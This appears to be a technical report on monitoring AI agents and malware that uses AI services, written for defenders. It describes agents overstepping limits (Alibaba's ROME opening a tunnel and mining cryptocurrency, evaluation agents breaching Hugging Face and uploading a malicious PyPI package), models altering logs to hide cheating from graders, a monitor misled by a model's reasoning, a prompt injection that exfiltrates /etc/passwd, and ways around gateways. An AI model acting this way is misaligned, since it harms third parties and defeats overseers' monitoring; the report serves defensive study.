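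The proxy therefore runs on the device, although it reads messages rather than processes or files. In the build example, it could record the history lookup and the ticket request, but not the shell command, because the shell is part of the agent and does not use MCP. It also covers only the servers whose start commands someone has edited, so an employee who adds another server in the usual way avoids it.

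An MCP proxy can supply evidence that an LLM gateway lacks. If the gateway logs the model's request for a ticket and the proxy logs the same call, the agent must have passed the request on. In the earlier example of a script that looks up 2,000 builds, the proxy could also log every lookup, but only if the script reached the server through the proxy.

The proxy still cannot observe what the tool does internally. One of CrowdStrike's examples is a tool that supposedly counts the letter R in "strawberry". Its description includes an instruction for the model to pass along its full system instructions, and a comment in the code marks where a real attacker would email them out. If a model obeyed, the proxy would log the stolen instructions as an argument and the number 3 as the result, but it would not log the email.

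A proxy that edits messages can also mislead the agent. In another example, CrowdStrike's proxy masks social security numbers in a tool's output, so the agent receives `*******7891`. If the proxy applies the same rule to inputs, a search for an employee by social security number returns an empty list, because the masked number matches nobody. The model could then conclude that the employee does not exist.

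### Other routes to a model

An agent can reach a model in several ways without using the company's gateway. The table shows what a sensor on the company's network can learn about each one, assuming that the traffic crosses that network and that encryption does not hide the server's name.

| Route | Example | Without decryption | With decryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | Claude Code to Anthropic | The provider's name | The model-side messages |
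| Aggregator | OpenRouter | The aggregator's name | The messages and the requested model |
| Relay | A private LiteLLM server | An unfamiliar name | Messages in a provider's usual format |
| Vendor's servers | Cursor | The vendor's name | What the editor and the vendor exchange |
| Model on the same machine | Ollama | Nothing from the model | Nothing from the model |
| Agent in a provider's cloud | GitHub's cloud agent | Visits to the provider | The task and whatever the user views |

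A direct connection is the easiest to recognise, though cloud platforms make this somewhat harder. Canale and Soulis note that services such as Azure OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock resell providers' models under the customer's own subdomain, so a search for the original provider's name would miss them.

An aggregator such as OpenRouter offers hundreds of models through one interface, so a company that blocks one model provider but allows OpenRouter may still be sending data to the blocked provider. To enforce the block, the company has to decrypt each request and check which model it is for.

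Relays are harder to find because they can have any name. A company can run LiteLLM to log its agents' requests, but an employee can also run it on a rented server as a relay that hides the real provider from the company. If the company decrypts the traffic, it can recognize a relay by the format of the messages, since a request to a relay usually looks like a request to the provider it stands in for.

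AI code editors such as Cursor and Windsurf, and assistants such as GitHub Copilot, usually send requests to their vendor's servers. Those servers build the final prompt, which may include added instructions or code, and send it to a model. A decrypting proxy at the company can read what leaves the laptop, such as the source code in Iqbal's Cursor logs, but not the final prompt. These requests don't pass through the company's gateway. Some assistants let users choose another model service, and a company could then enter its gateway's address.

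When a model runs on an employee's own machine, the software that runs it can supply the records the network lacks. Splunk's *Close AI Monitoring Blind Spots With OpenAI and Anthropic Add-Ons* describes an add-on that lists the models on Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM servers and checks whether the servers are working. Mishra's *Detecting unauthorized tool calls using Ollama and Splunk*, presented at the DEF CON 34 security conference, describes a way to look for forbidden tool calls by models on Ollama. Both approaches require access to the machine or server, so they don't help with models the company hasn't found. A company can also place a gateway in front of local models it runs itself.

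GitHub's cloud agent edits files and runs tests on GitHub's infrastructure. An employee's laptop sends the task and may later download the finished code, but the commands and their results pass between machines the employer does not control. The remaining evidence is what the provider records and the code changes the agent proposes.

### Closing the gaps

A company can set its firewall to block connections to model providers from every machine except the gateway. This works for services whose names or addresses the company knows, and Agent Detector's catalog of model addresses could serve as a starting list. The block does not stop an unknown relay, a local model or a laptop on another network. It may also break small features. For example, if the firewall blocks Claude Code's direct connections to Anthropic, fast mode can report a connection error while ordinary requests continue through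 the gateway. Direct connections to MCP servers need their own rule, such as the one Cloudflare offers.

Some agents can enforce the route themselves. Administrators can set Claude Code's `allowedProviders` to `["customEndpoint"]` and fix the gateway's address in the same managed file. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then won't start a session with any other destination, including Anthropic itself or a developer's own proxy. Unlike a firewall rule, this setting still works when a laptop is on a home network. But it applies only to Claude Code 2.1.285 and later, and an employee can switch to a different agent.

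The company can also keep its provider keys on the gateway and give developers only gateway credentials. An agent that contacts the provider directly then has no company key to use, and the company can cut off one developer by revoking one credential. A developer with a personal Claude subscription can get around this restriction because Anthropic accepts the subscription's login directly. With only the gateway's address set, Claude Code sends its requests through the gateway but still uses the saved login.

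Records from the model provider or hosting service can reveal traffic that missed the gateway. According to Soto's *Using Splunk to Monitor AWS Bedrock Claude Security*, Amazon Bedrock's logs include who called the model, the instructions, the tools and how much data came back. A company could compare these logs with its gateway's. If a request appears only in Bedrock's logs, either it bypassed the gateway or the gateway lost the record.

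Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents* describes a product that collects Claude activity from Anthropic's Compliance API. It can also receive records that agents and applications send through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for reporting what software does. Neither source needs a gateway. However, a provider's audit records cover only accounts the company controls, so they would miss an employee's personal account. Like the gateway's logs, they also depend on what the agent reports.

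### The gateway as a target

A gateway brings together the company's provider keys and the prompts, files and command results of every agent that uses it. An attacker who controls the gateway can read all of these and also change the model's replies. If the attacker replaced a harmless shell command with a destructive one, the agent could not tell that the model had not sent it.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. Both had malicious code in `proxy_server.py`, which is part of the gateway. Version 1.82.8 also included a type of file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the code could run even if nobody started the gateway. The code searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and environment variables, where many gateways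 keep their provider keys. It then encrypted what it found and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, a domain that LiteLLM does not own.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the attack to Trivy, a tool that checks software for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's build system automatically installed the latest version of Trivy, which had been compromised. All build steps shared an environment that held long-lasting credentials for publishing releases. The attackers apparently stole those credentials and uploaded their packages straight to PyPI, without changing LiteLLM's public source code.

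Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* says PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, about three hours after the upload. The longer period is the safer assumption, and LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check their version. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that someone used the owner's account to close the public warning on GitHub and that hundreds of bots flooded the discussion.

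Companies that used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway, were not affected because the image installs fixed versions of its components. Developers who did not run the gateway could also have installed a malicious version without knowing it, because other AI tools include LiteLLM as a component.

Attackers have also targeted running gateways. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports 2,721 suspicious requests from 21 addresses between 7 April and 1 June 2026. All but 17 were sent to a LiteLLM function that tests the connection to a model service. The sender names the host to test, and the attackers aim to make the gateway send a key there. The requests do not show that any attempt succeeded. Zenity Labs attributes them to a single automated tool because they were so similar.

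Network controls can limit both kinds of attack. A gateway normally needs to contact only a few model providers and the systems that store its logs, so a firewall can block its connections to everything else. This rule would have stopped the malicious LiteLLM versions on a gateway from sending credentials to `models.litellm.cloud`, even though they encrypted the stolen data so that a decrypting proxy could not have read it. It would also stop a connection test from delivering a key to an attacker's host. The rule is much harder to apply to developers' laptops and build servers, which also installed LiteLLM, because they routinely contact many sites.

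## How SesameOp sent commands through OpenAI's API

A firewall that allows connections only to well-known AI services does not stop an attacker who uses one of those services. In November 2025 Microsoft described SesameOp, a backdoor that fetched its commands from OpenAI's Assistants API at `api.openai.com`, an address that many companies allow. Microsoft's incident response team had found it in July 2025, in a network where intruders had been present for several months. Microsoft concluded that the intruders wanted long-term access for espionage.

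The attackers, not a model, wrote the commands, and OpenAI's service only stored them until the malware fetched them. One component was named `OpenAIAgent.Netapi64`, but it used neither OpenAI's agent-building software nor its models. Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the attackers' account and found a limited number of API calls and no use of a model. SesameOp was therefore ordinary remote-controlled malware rather than an agent, although its traffic went to the same address as an agent's.

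### An AI service as a mailbox

The Assistants API let developers save an "assistant", a set of instructions for a model with a name and a description. It also stored conversations on OpenAI's servers, in threads. An application would normally add a user's message to a thread and then start a run, in which a model read the thread and replied. SesameOp used the storage without the runs:

1. The malware listed the assistants in the attackers' account, using an API key that the attackers had built into it.
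2. It read each assistant's description, which contained one of three labels: wait, new order or result.
3. If there was a new order, it fetched the message that the assistant pointed to, then deleted both the message and the assistant.
4. It decrypted the order and ran it on the infected machine.
5. It encrypted the output, posted it as a new message and created an assistant with the "result" label, so that the attackers could find it.

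Microsoft says SesameOp misused normal features of OpenAI's service and did not exploit a flaw in it. MITRE's *AI Service API* now lists the general method of sending an attacker's commands inside an AI service's normal traffic. According to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*, the company shut down the Assistants API on 26 August 2026, so SesameOp can no longer work in its original form. But conversations, which replaced threads, also store messages on OpenAI's servers, and many services unrelated to AI store messages too.

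### What each observer could have known

Microsoft published no recordings of the traffic, but the malware's design shows what each observer could have learned:

| Observer | Could have known | Could not have known |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall without decryption | That a machine contacted OpenAI, when, and how much data passed | Which API calls it made, or whether it used a model |
| Decrypting proxy | The API calls, the attackers' key, the labels and the infected machine's name | The orders and their output, which had their own encryption |
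| LLM gateway | Nothing, because the malware did not use it | Everything |
| Device-level sensor | Which program opened the connection and which libraries it loaded | The orders, unless it also recorded what the malware ran |
| OpenAI | The account, its API calls and the objects stored in it | The orders and their output |

A decrypting proxy could have flagged SesameOp as suspicious without reading its commands. A company could have written a rule to look for programs that store and fetch messages but never start a run, which means they never use the AI model. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule, and it would probably also flag harmless scripts that list or clean up old assistants.

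If the proxy had kept full copies of the traffic, investigators with a copy of the malware could have decrypted many of the orders later, using the private key it contained. The recordings would have been valuable because the malware deleted each order from OpenAI's servers after fetching it. The output would have been harder to read because the malware encrypted it with a public key, and only someone with the matching private key, presumably the attackers, could decrypt it.

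OpenAI was also less able to detect the misuse than a model provider usually is, because this account produced no prompts or replies for safety classifiers to check. OpenAI identified and disabled the API key and the account after Microsoft shared its findings.

### How investigators found it

Microsoft's investigation began on the infected machines, where its team found web shells, small programs that let an intruder run commands on a server. The web shells received their commands from malicious processes. The attackers had hidden these processes in utilities belonging to Visual Studio, Microsoft's software for developers, by making the utilities load malicious libraries. The team then searched for other Visual Studio utilities that loaded unusual libraries and found files that could communicate outside the network, including SesameOp. None of these steps depended on noticing the connections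 to OpenAI.

For other companies, Microsoft published a query that starts from those connections. It searches a table called `DeviceNetworkEvents`, in which each row describes a network event and the process behind it. Here is a slightly shortened version:

```
DeviceNetworkEvents
| where RemoteUrl endswith "api.openai.com"
| summarize Connections = count()
    by Day = bin(Timestamp, 1d), DeviceName,
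       InitiatingProcessFileName
| summarize Total = sum(Connections), Days = dcount(Day),
            Devices = dcount(DeviceName)
    by InitiatingProcessFileName
```

The second line keeps only connections to OpenAI's API. The first `summarize` counts them for each day, device and program. The second merges those counts into one row per program, with its total connections, the number of days on which it connected and the number of devices it ran on. The result might look like this, with invented values for a 30-day period:

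| Program | Connections | Days | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| `python.exe` | 48,210 | 30 | 64 |
| `Code.exe` | 21,775 | 22 | 91 |
| `buildhelper.exe` | 4,320 | 30 | 1 |

The first two rows are what a company with many developers would expect. The third has the fewest connections but deserves the most attention, because a build utility on a single machine contacted OpenAI every day, including weekends, on average once every ten minutes. This may be harmless, for instance if a developer added an AI feature to the build, so an analyst has to check the machine.

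The query finds candidates, which an analyst then has to judge. SesameOp ran inside another program, so the query would list it under that program's name. Checking the program's hash, a fingerprint of its file, might not help, because the malicious code was in a separate library. Grouping by name can also hide an infection. If the attackers had chosen a program that legitimately contacts OpenAI on 91 machines, the query would have counted the infected machine together with the others. An analyst can partly avoid this by stopping after the first `summarize`, which keeps the devices separate.

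The query misses some connections. According to Microsoft's reference for the table, the records come from Defender for Endpoint, the company's device-level sensor, and `RemoteUrl` may contain either a domain name or a full web address. A machine without that sensor therefore contributes no rows, and the filter would skip a full address with a path after `api.openai.com` because the address doesn't end in those characters.

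A company's own web proxy can cause a larger gap. Microsoft's *Investigate connection events that occur behind forward proxies* warns that a simple connection monitor records the proxy as the destination. The query would then find nothing. SesameOp was built to use a proxy, either one named in its settings or the system's default. Administrators have to turn on network protection, at least in audit mode, to record the real domain.

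Splunk's *Analytics Story* on SesameOp includes a similar detection, which looks for DNS queries to AI platforms in logs from Windows devices. Splunk classes it as an anomaly detection, meaning that it flags unusual activity that may be harmless. The detection can have the same gap, because programs that use a web proxy usually leave the DNS lookup to the proxy.

### Malware that does ask a model for commands

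LAMEHUG came to light in the same month as SesameOp but, unlike SesameOp, gets its commands from a model. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) summarises the findings of CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team. Attackers used a compromised email account to send the malware to government bodies. CERT-UA links the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services.

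According to CERT-UA's explanation in The Hacker News' *CERT-UA Discovers LAMEHUG Malware* (2025), LAMEHUG sends fixed task descriptions to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder model through the API of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, reproduces two of these requests. One is for Windows commands that collect information about the computer and its network, and the other is for commands that copy documents from the user's folders. LAMEHUG runs the commands it receives and sends the results to a server the attackers control. Google had not previously observed malware querying a language model in a live operation.

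Even LAMEHUG isn't quite an agent. The results go to the attackers instead of back to the model, so the model can't use them to choose its next step.

PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in June 2025, requests code, not commands, from Google's Gemini model. Every hour, one version requests a rewrite of its entire source code so that antivirus software won't recognise it. Google judged PROMPTFLUX experimental. The developers had disabled some of its functions, and it couldn't yet compromise a device.

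A later example, the Android backdoor PROMPTSPY, comes closer to an agent. It sends Gemini a description of everything on the screen, and Gemini returns an action, such as a tap or swipe, and the coordinates for it (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, May 2026).

On the network, the four programs differ mainly in what a decrypting proxy could read:

| Malware | AI service | Sent to the service | Returned by the service | Readable after TLS decryption? |
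|---|---|---|---|---|
| SesameOp | OpenAI | Output of earlier orders | The attackers' orders | Only the API calls and labels |
| LAMEHUG | Hugging Face | Fixed requests in English | Windows commands | Yes |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini | Requests for new code | Program code | Yes |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini | The contents of the screen | Taps and swipes | Yes |

The last three have to send requests that a model can understand, so they can't encrypt the content itself as SesameOp did. Splunk's *Analytics Story* on LAMEHUG mentions that the malware's prompts may be in Base64, but anyone can decode that. Because the requests are fixed, a company with a decrypting proxy could search for their exact wording once researchers had published it. Without decryption, the company would see encrypted connections to a legitimate AI service from all four programs.

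A proxy may also inspect a request and detect nothing wrong. HONESTCUE, malware described in the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), prompts Gemini for code that downloads and starts another program, as ordinary installers and updaters do. Google notes that the prompt is not malicious in itself and would probably not look malicious to someone who didn't know that malware had sent it.

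LAMEHUG sends stolen documents to a different server, so a network sensor has a second opportunity to detect it. That server may not look suspicious either, since SSSCIP reports that the attackers ran their infrastructure on legitimate systems they had compromised. SesameOp sent its output back through OpenAI, so it didn't need a second destination.

How much the first connection stands out depends on the company. Splunk considers traffic to the Hugging Face API abnormal in most businesses. Netskope's *Shadow AI Risks Proliferate*, based on data from 2025, found users downloading resources from Hugging Face at 67% of organisations, but downloading a model is different from sending requests to one. It also found users making API calls to `api.openai.com` at 66% of organisations. At most of those, alerting on every such connection would have been useless against SesameOp.

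### Approving a destination and approving a use

An allowlist entry for `api.openai.com` would have let SesameOp's connections through. It permits traffic to that domain whether the traffic uses the company's own account or an attacker's, whether it comes from a coding agent or a hijacked utility, and whether it carries a question for a model or a stored command.

A company can apply the firewall rule by machine, blocking model providers on a web server that never uses a model while allowing them on developers' laptops. A stricter rule lets only the company's LLM gateway contact model providers. Malware with the attackers' own OpenAI key then can't reach OpenAI directly, and the gateway would reject the key.

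Another option is to restrict which accounts can be used from a company's network. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a header, `anthropic-allowed-org-ids`, that the company's proxy adds to each request to list the allowed organisations. Anthropic then rejects requests from any other organisation, including requests that use an API key. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to add the header. If attackers built a version of SesameOp for Anthropic's API and used their own account, this control would block its requests on any connection that passed through the proxy.

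OpenAI's *Corporate network controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a similar header that limits which ChatGPT workspaces employees can use. SesameOp used an API key and never logged in to a workspace, so this header would probably not have stopped it.

Restrictions by account also fail if attackers steal the company's own key, because the provider then sees a request from an approved organisation's account. Google thinks LAMEHUG probably used stolen tokens to reach Hugging Face, though not necessarily its victims' tokens.

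## How firewall alerts exposed an agent on Alibaba's training servers

An agent in training at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, set off firewall alerts that looked like signs of an ordinary break-in. SesameOp was the opposite case, ordinary malware whose connections resembled an agent's. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on the Alibaba agent's model, ROME, describes the incident.

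ROME learned partly through reinforcement learning. In each attempt, called an episode, it worked on a task inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the agent's actions. The training system then scored the attempt and adjusted the model. ROCK, the software that manages the sandboxes, can run tens of thousands of them at once, with several on the same machine, and can restrict each one's network access. Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which was separate from ROCK, monitored traffic from the servers.

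### From firewall alerts to tool calls

Early one morning, the firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to probe or reach resources on the internal network, and others were traffic resembling cryptocurrency mining. Intruders often do both after breaking into a server, to find more machines to attack and to make money from the computing power. The developers first suspected an intruder or a mistake in the rules for outgoing traffic.

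The violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their system telemetry and the training records of each episode. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code. In the model's logs for those episodes, they found that the agent had itself started the steps that led to the traffic. The task prompts contained no instructions to do this, and the tasks did not require it.

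An invented example shows why matching times is not enough:

| Source | Time | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | 05:12:41 | Server 14 contacts an outside address, and the traffic resembles mining |
| Episode 301 | 05:12:20–05:12:29 | Runs unit tests |
| Episode 318 | 05:12:38–05:12:39 | Downloads a program and starts it in the background |
| Episode 344 | 05:12:40–05:12:52 | Compiles a library |

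The times alone suggest episode 344, whose command was running when the alert came. But the program from episode 318 could have kept sending traffic after its tool call ended, and if the two systems' clocks differ by a few seconds, the times may point to the wrong episode. The firewall identifies only the server, which all three sandboxes share, so an analyst has to read the commands.

Repeated alerts make a match more convincing. If a randomly chosen moment has probability *p* of matching a suspicious episode, then *n* unrelated alerts would all match by chance with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.1 and five alerts, that is 1 in 100,000. However, fifty alerts from one program should count as a single event. On a busy cluster, *p* is also close to 1 if any tool call counts as a match, because some agent is nearly always running code. ROME's developers give neither *p* nor *n*, so the commands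 in the logs are much better evidence than the timing. They appear to have matched alerts to episodes in a one-off investigation, whereas AgentSight links model replies to system events automatically.

### What the firewall could and could not establish

| Question | Firewall log | Agent's training records |
|---|---|---|
| Did a server send forbidden traffic? | Yes | Only if someone recognises it in the commands |
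| When, and from which server? | Yes | They show when each tool call ran |
| Which episode did it come from? | No | Yes, after matching |
| Which command caused it? | No | Yes, if the command's effects are clear |
| Did the task call for it? | No | Yes, from the prompt |
| Why did the agent do it? | No | Only what the model wrote about its reasons |

In what the developers call the most striking case, the agent opened an encrypted tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Such a tunnel can let someone outside reach the machine even when rules block incoming connections, because the connection starts from inside. A firewall can record the tunnel but can't read what passes through it. The developers don't say how they identified the tunnel's purpose, but they most likely learned it from the agent's commands.

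The agent also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for training. Training normally uses these processors heavily, so the network traffic was probably a clearer sign of mining than the processor load.

Training records can also leave out the programs that a command starts, as with `make test` in the build example. Sysdig counts about seven processes for every action in an agent's log, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, though it has an interest in a high number because it sells device-level monitoring.

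The developers' first warning came from the firewall, but they could perhaps have found the commands without it. In one mode, ROCK sends all of an agent's requests to the model through a proxy, and each request contains the full conversation so far. This proxy sits where an LLM gateway would, so a monitor there could have checked each tool call in the model's reply before the agent ran it. The developers don't say whether the affected episodes used this mode.

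### What changed afterwards and what remains unknown

In response, the developers analysed the logs from the whole dataset and sorted the problems into three groups: safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. They then built a system that plants hazards in otherwise harmless tasks through prompts, code repositories or tools. In one example, the system nudges an agent editing code towards changing protected system files as a shortcut. The developers produced solutions that avoid each kind of hazard and used them in later training.

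Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers also placed tighter restrictions on the model. The developers' account of the incident mentions no change to the sandboxes or the firewall, and doesn't report whether the violations stopped.

The account also leaves out the date, the commands, and the number of alerts and episodes. It doesn't explain how the traffic left the sandboxes, whose network restrictions could have been missing, too loose or faulty. It doesn't say whether anyone outside used the tunnel or who would have received the mined currency.

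The missing commands matter most for judging the developers' explanation that the behaviour emerged as a side effect of reinforcement learning. If the agent wrote and started a mining program, that would support their explanation. But it could have installed an infected package while trying to finish its task, which would be a different problem, closer to the hidden code that ShieldNet looks for. The developers write that the agent started the steps "that led to these network actions", which could describe either case. The tunnel is harder to explain as an accident, since they say the agent both established and used it.

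### How three other organisations noticed their agents

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents had reached outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic reported this in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and AISI in its *Incident Report* (2026). The organisations had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

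| Organisation | What first revealed the outside activity | What linked it to the agents | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | A network alert | Transcripts | Up to 3 days |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face's own monitoring | Credentials and other shared traces | About 9 days |
| Anthropic | A review of transcripts | The same transcripts | Up to about 7 months |

None of the three learned of its agents' actions from an outside complaint. In the closest case, OpenAI's, the victim published an account of the attack without knowing who was behind it.

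AISI's discovery most resembled Alibaba's. On 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. A full review of transcripts then found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, the earliest on 25 July. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

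AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so a connection to GitHub was not suspicious. Monitoring caught the agent only because it used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. If the agent had used only ordinary encrypted connections, the same monitoring might have missed it. AISI acknowledges that this was general security monitoring, and that a monitor built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. AISI is now adding one, along with finer controls on network access. People on GitHub had also become suspicious of the code. A maintainer refused to approve it, and a member of the public tested it in an isolated environment.

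### OpenAI's early warnings

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access. Agents could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's internal network, and they found ways to make it send requests to outside sites for them. These requests would appear to a sensor at the network's edge to come from Artifactory, which normally needed to contact outside sites. Finding the agent behind a request would also require Artifactory's logs.

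OpenAI received a network warning before the intrusion into Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find services it can reach. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents made Artifactory unavailable. Responders rebuilt it after finding that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

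The port sweep alert therefore worked, as did the first step of the investigation. The decision that followed was wrong, perhaps because scanning is normal for an agent in a hacking test. Stopping that run might not have prevented the later intrusion, which relied on a different flaw in Artifactory, but OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion independently. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to a system in which a language model sorts security alerts and links related ones. The company could reconstruct the attack from its logs of more than 17,000 events and concluded that autonomous agents had carried it out. It could not tell which model the agents used, but OpenAI's records identified it.

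OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual account activity involving Artifactory led OpenAI to investigate its agents again. A day later, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Its investigators had found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. These shared details linked the two cases much more firmly than matching times could have.

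OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models write before they act. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made this estimate already knowing what to look for. OpenAI is also adding detectors for intrusions, data theft and unusual traffic volumes, and sensors on the machines themselves.

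### Anthropic's search through transcripts

Anthropic found its incidents without any alert. It began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and by the next day had identified three cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the test environments, had noticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not detected the activity either.

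One of the models had scanned about 9,000 targets. Another had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but the removal did not lead anyone to Anthropic. Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

An alert on any connection to a public address would have been unusually effective here, with few false positives, because the test environments were supposed to have no internet access. AISI could not have used this rule because its agents needed the internet to download tools.

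Transcript searches can also miss incidents. The first review missed a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that this search flagged. The review found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, and no others as serious. A log of outgoing connections could have shown directly which environments were online.

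A transcript can also mislead the monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested new monitors that examine a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to treat the harm as not real. A firewall would have flagged the connection to PyPI anyway, because it doesn't read the model's reasoning.

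Agents may also try to change the records. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the observed attempts to alter the tool-use records affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors read. An organisation that relies on transcripts to explain a network alert has to store them where the agent can't reach them.

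## Recording commands on the device with AgentSight, AgentLoupe and client hooks

ROME's developers had to match firewall alerts to the agent's commands by hand, because the two records came from different systems. Monitoring software on the machine where an agent runs can record both a command and its effects. Researchers have built such monitors with eBPF, which runs small, checked programs in the Linux kernel. Hooks are scripts that the agent program starts at set points in its loop. They are simpler to install and also work on Windows and macOS, but they record only what the agent program passes to them.

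### Reading model traffic before encryption

AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues described in August 2025, copies model-side traffic inside the agent's own process. A program that uses OpenSSL, a common encryption library, passes readable text to the function `SSL_write` for encryption and gets decrypted text back from `SSL_read`. AgentSight has the kernel run a small eBPF program that copies the text whenever the agent calls either function. Unlike a decrypting proxy, AgentSight needs no certificate of its own, so certificate pinning doesn't stop it.

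Other eBPF programs record new processes, opened files and network connections. A busy computer produces many of these events, so AgentSight tracks which processes the agent started, directly or through other processes, and discards events from the rest before they leave the kernel.

Suppose the model in the build example tells the agent to run the tests again. AgentSight might record the following, with invented values:

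| Seconds after the reply | Process | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 4080, the agent | `SSL_read` returns a tool call: `make test` |
| 0.12 | 4101, started by 4080 | Runs `make test` |
| 0.18 | 4102, started by 4101 | Runs `python run_tests.py` |
| 0.31 | 4102 | Opens `fixtures.json` |
| 9.40 | 4102 | Connects to 203.0.113.9 |

AgentSight uses three signals to link such events to the model's reply. The first is process ancestry, which leads from process 4102 through 4101 back to the agent. The second is timing, with a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply. The third is argument matching, where a file name, web address or command in the reply reappears in a system call.

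All three signals link `make test` to the reply. The Python script and the file match on ancestry and timing, but the model never mentioned them. The connection matches only on ancestry, which identifies the agent but not the reply, because the agent may have received several others by then. Zheng and colleagues claim that the signals together definitively establish causes. They don't explain what AgentSight does when the signals disagree or measure how often its links are right.

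Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, warn against joining the two kinds of record by time, because several subagents may be working at once and may share a process. Their system links a logged command to a process only if exactly one process in the time window fits. In tests with artificial event records, this rule still produced a wrong link when the monitor had missed the true process and only one similar process remained.

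### The prompt injection test

To test AgentSight against an attack, Zheng and colleagues told a coding agent to download and build a C project. The project's README file sent the agent to a web page containing a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent read `/etc/passwd`, a file that lists a Linux machine's user accounts, and send it to an outside server, using a command that looked like part of the build.

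AgentSight captured 521 events, from the visit to the web page to the transfer, and merged them into 37. It then gave the merged trace to a second language model with instructions to act as a security analyst. This model reported an attack with high confidence because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated task.

The merging cut the material to read by 93%, but this figure doesn't measure how often attacks are detected. The test had one attack and no harmless build for comparison, so it gives no false positive rate. The trace also contained text the attacker had written, so a hidden prompt could contain instructions for the second model as well as the agent. Zheng and colleagues don't report testing this.

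In another test, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments. The second model identified the loop and its cause. Doing so required no system events, and an LLM gateway's log would probably have been enough.

AgentSight slowed Claude Code by 0.4% when it compiled a repository, 3.4% when it studied one and 4.9% when it wrote code. The widely quoted figure of under 3% is the average of these three results. Each comparison used only three runs with AgentSight and three without, and the slowdown for writing code was 1.1 seconds on a task of about 23 seconds. Differences in how quickly the model replied could account for some of that slowdown.

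### Dependence on the encryption library

Probes on `SSL_read` and `SSL_write` work only if the monitor can find those functions. Many programs share the operating system's copy of OpenSSL, but Claude Code and programs that run on Node.js have their own copy inside the program file, so a monitor attached to the shared library would capture nothing from them. AgentSight instead locates the program file and attaches to the functions there.

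AgentSight can't do the same for Cursor. According to Zheng and colleagues' documentation, Cursor mostly runs on macOS or Windows, and its encryption code is in a file without the function names that a probe needs. Cursor also sends its messages in a binary format, so AgentSight wouldn't recognise them as model traffic even if it captured them. For Cursor, and for other agents on machines without eBPF, AgentSight reads the session files that the agent writes. These may be useful for finding errors, but they aren't an independent record of what the agent did.

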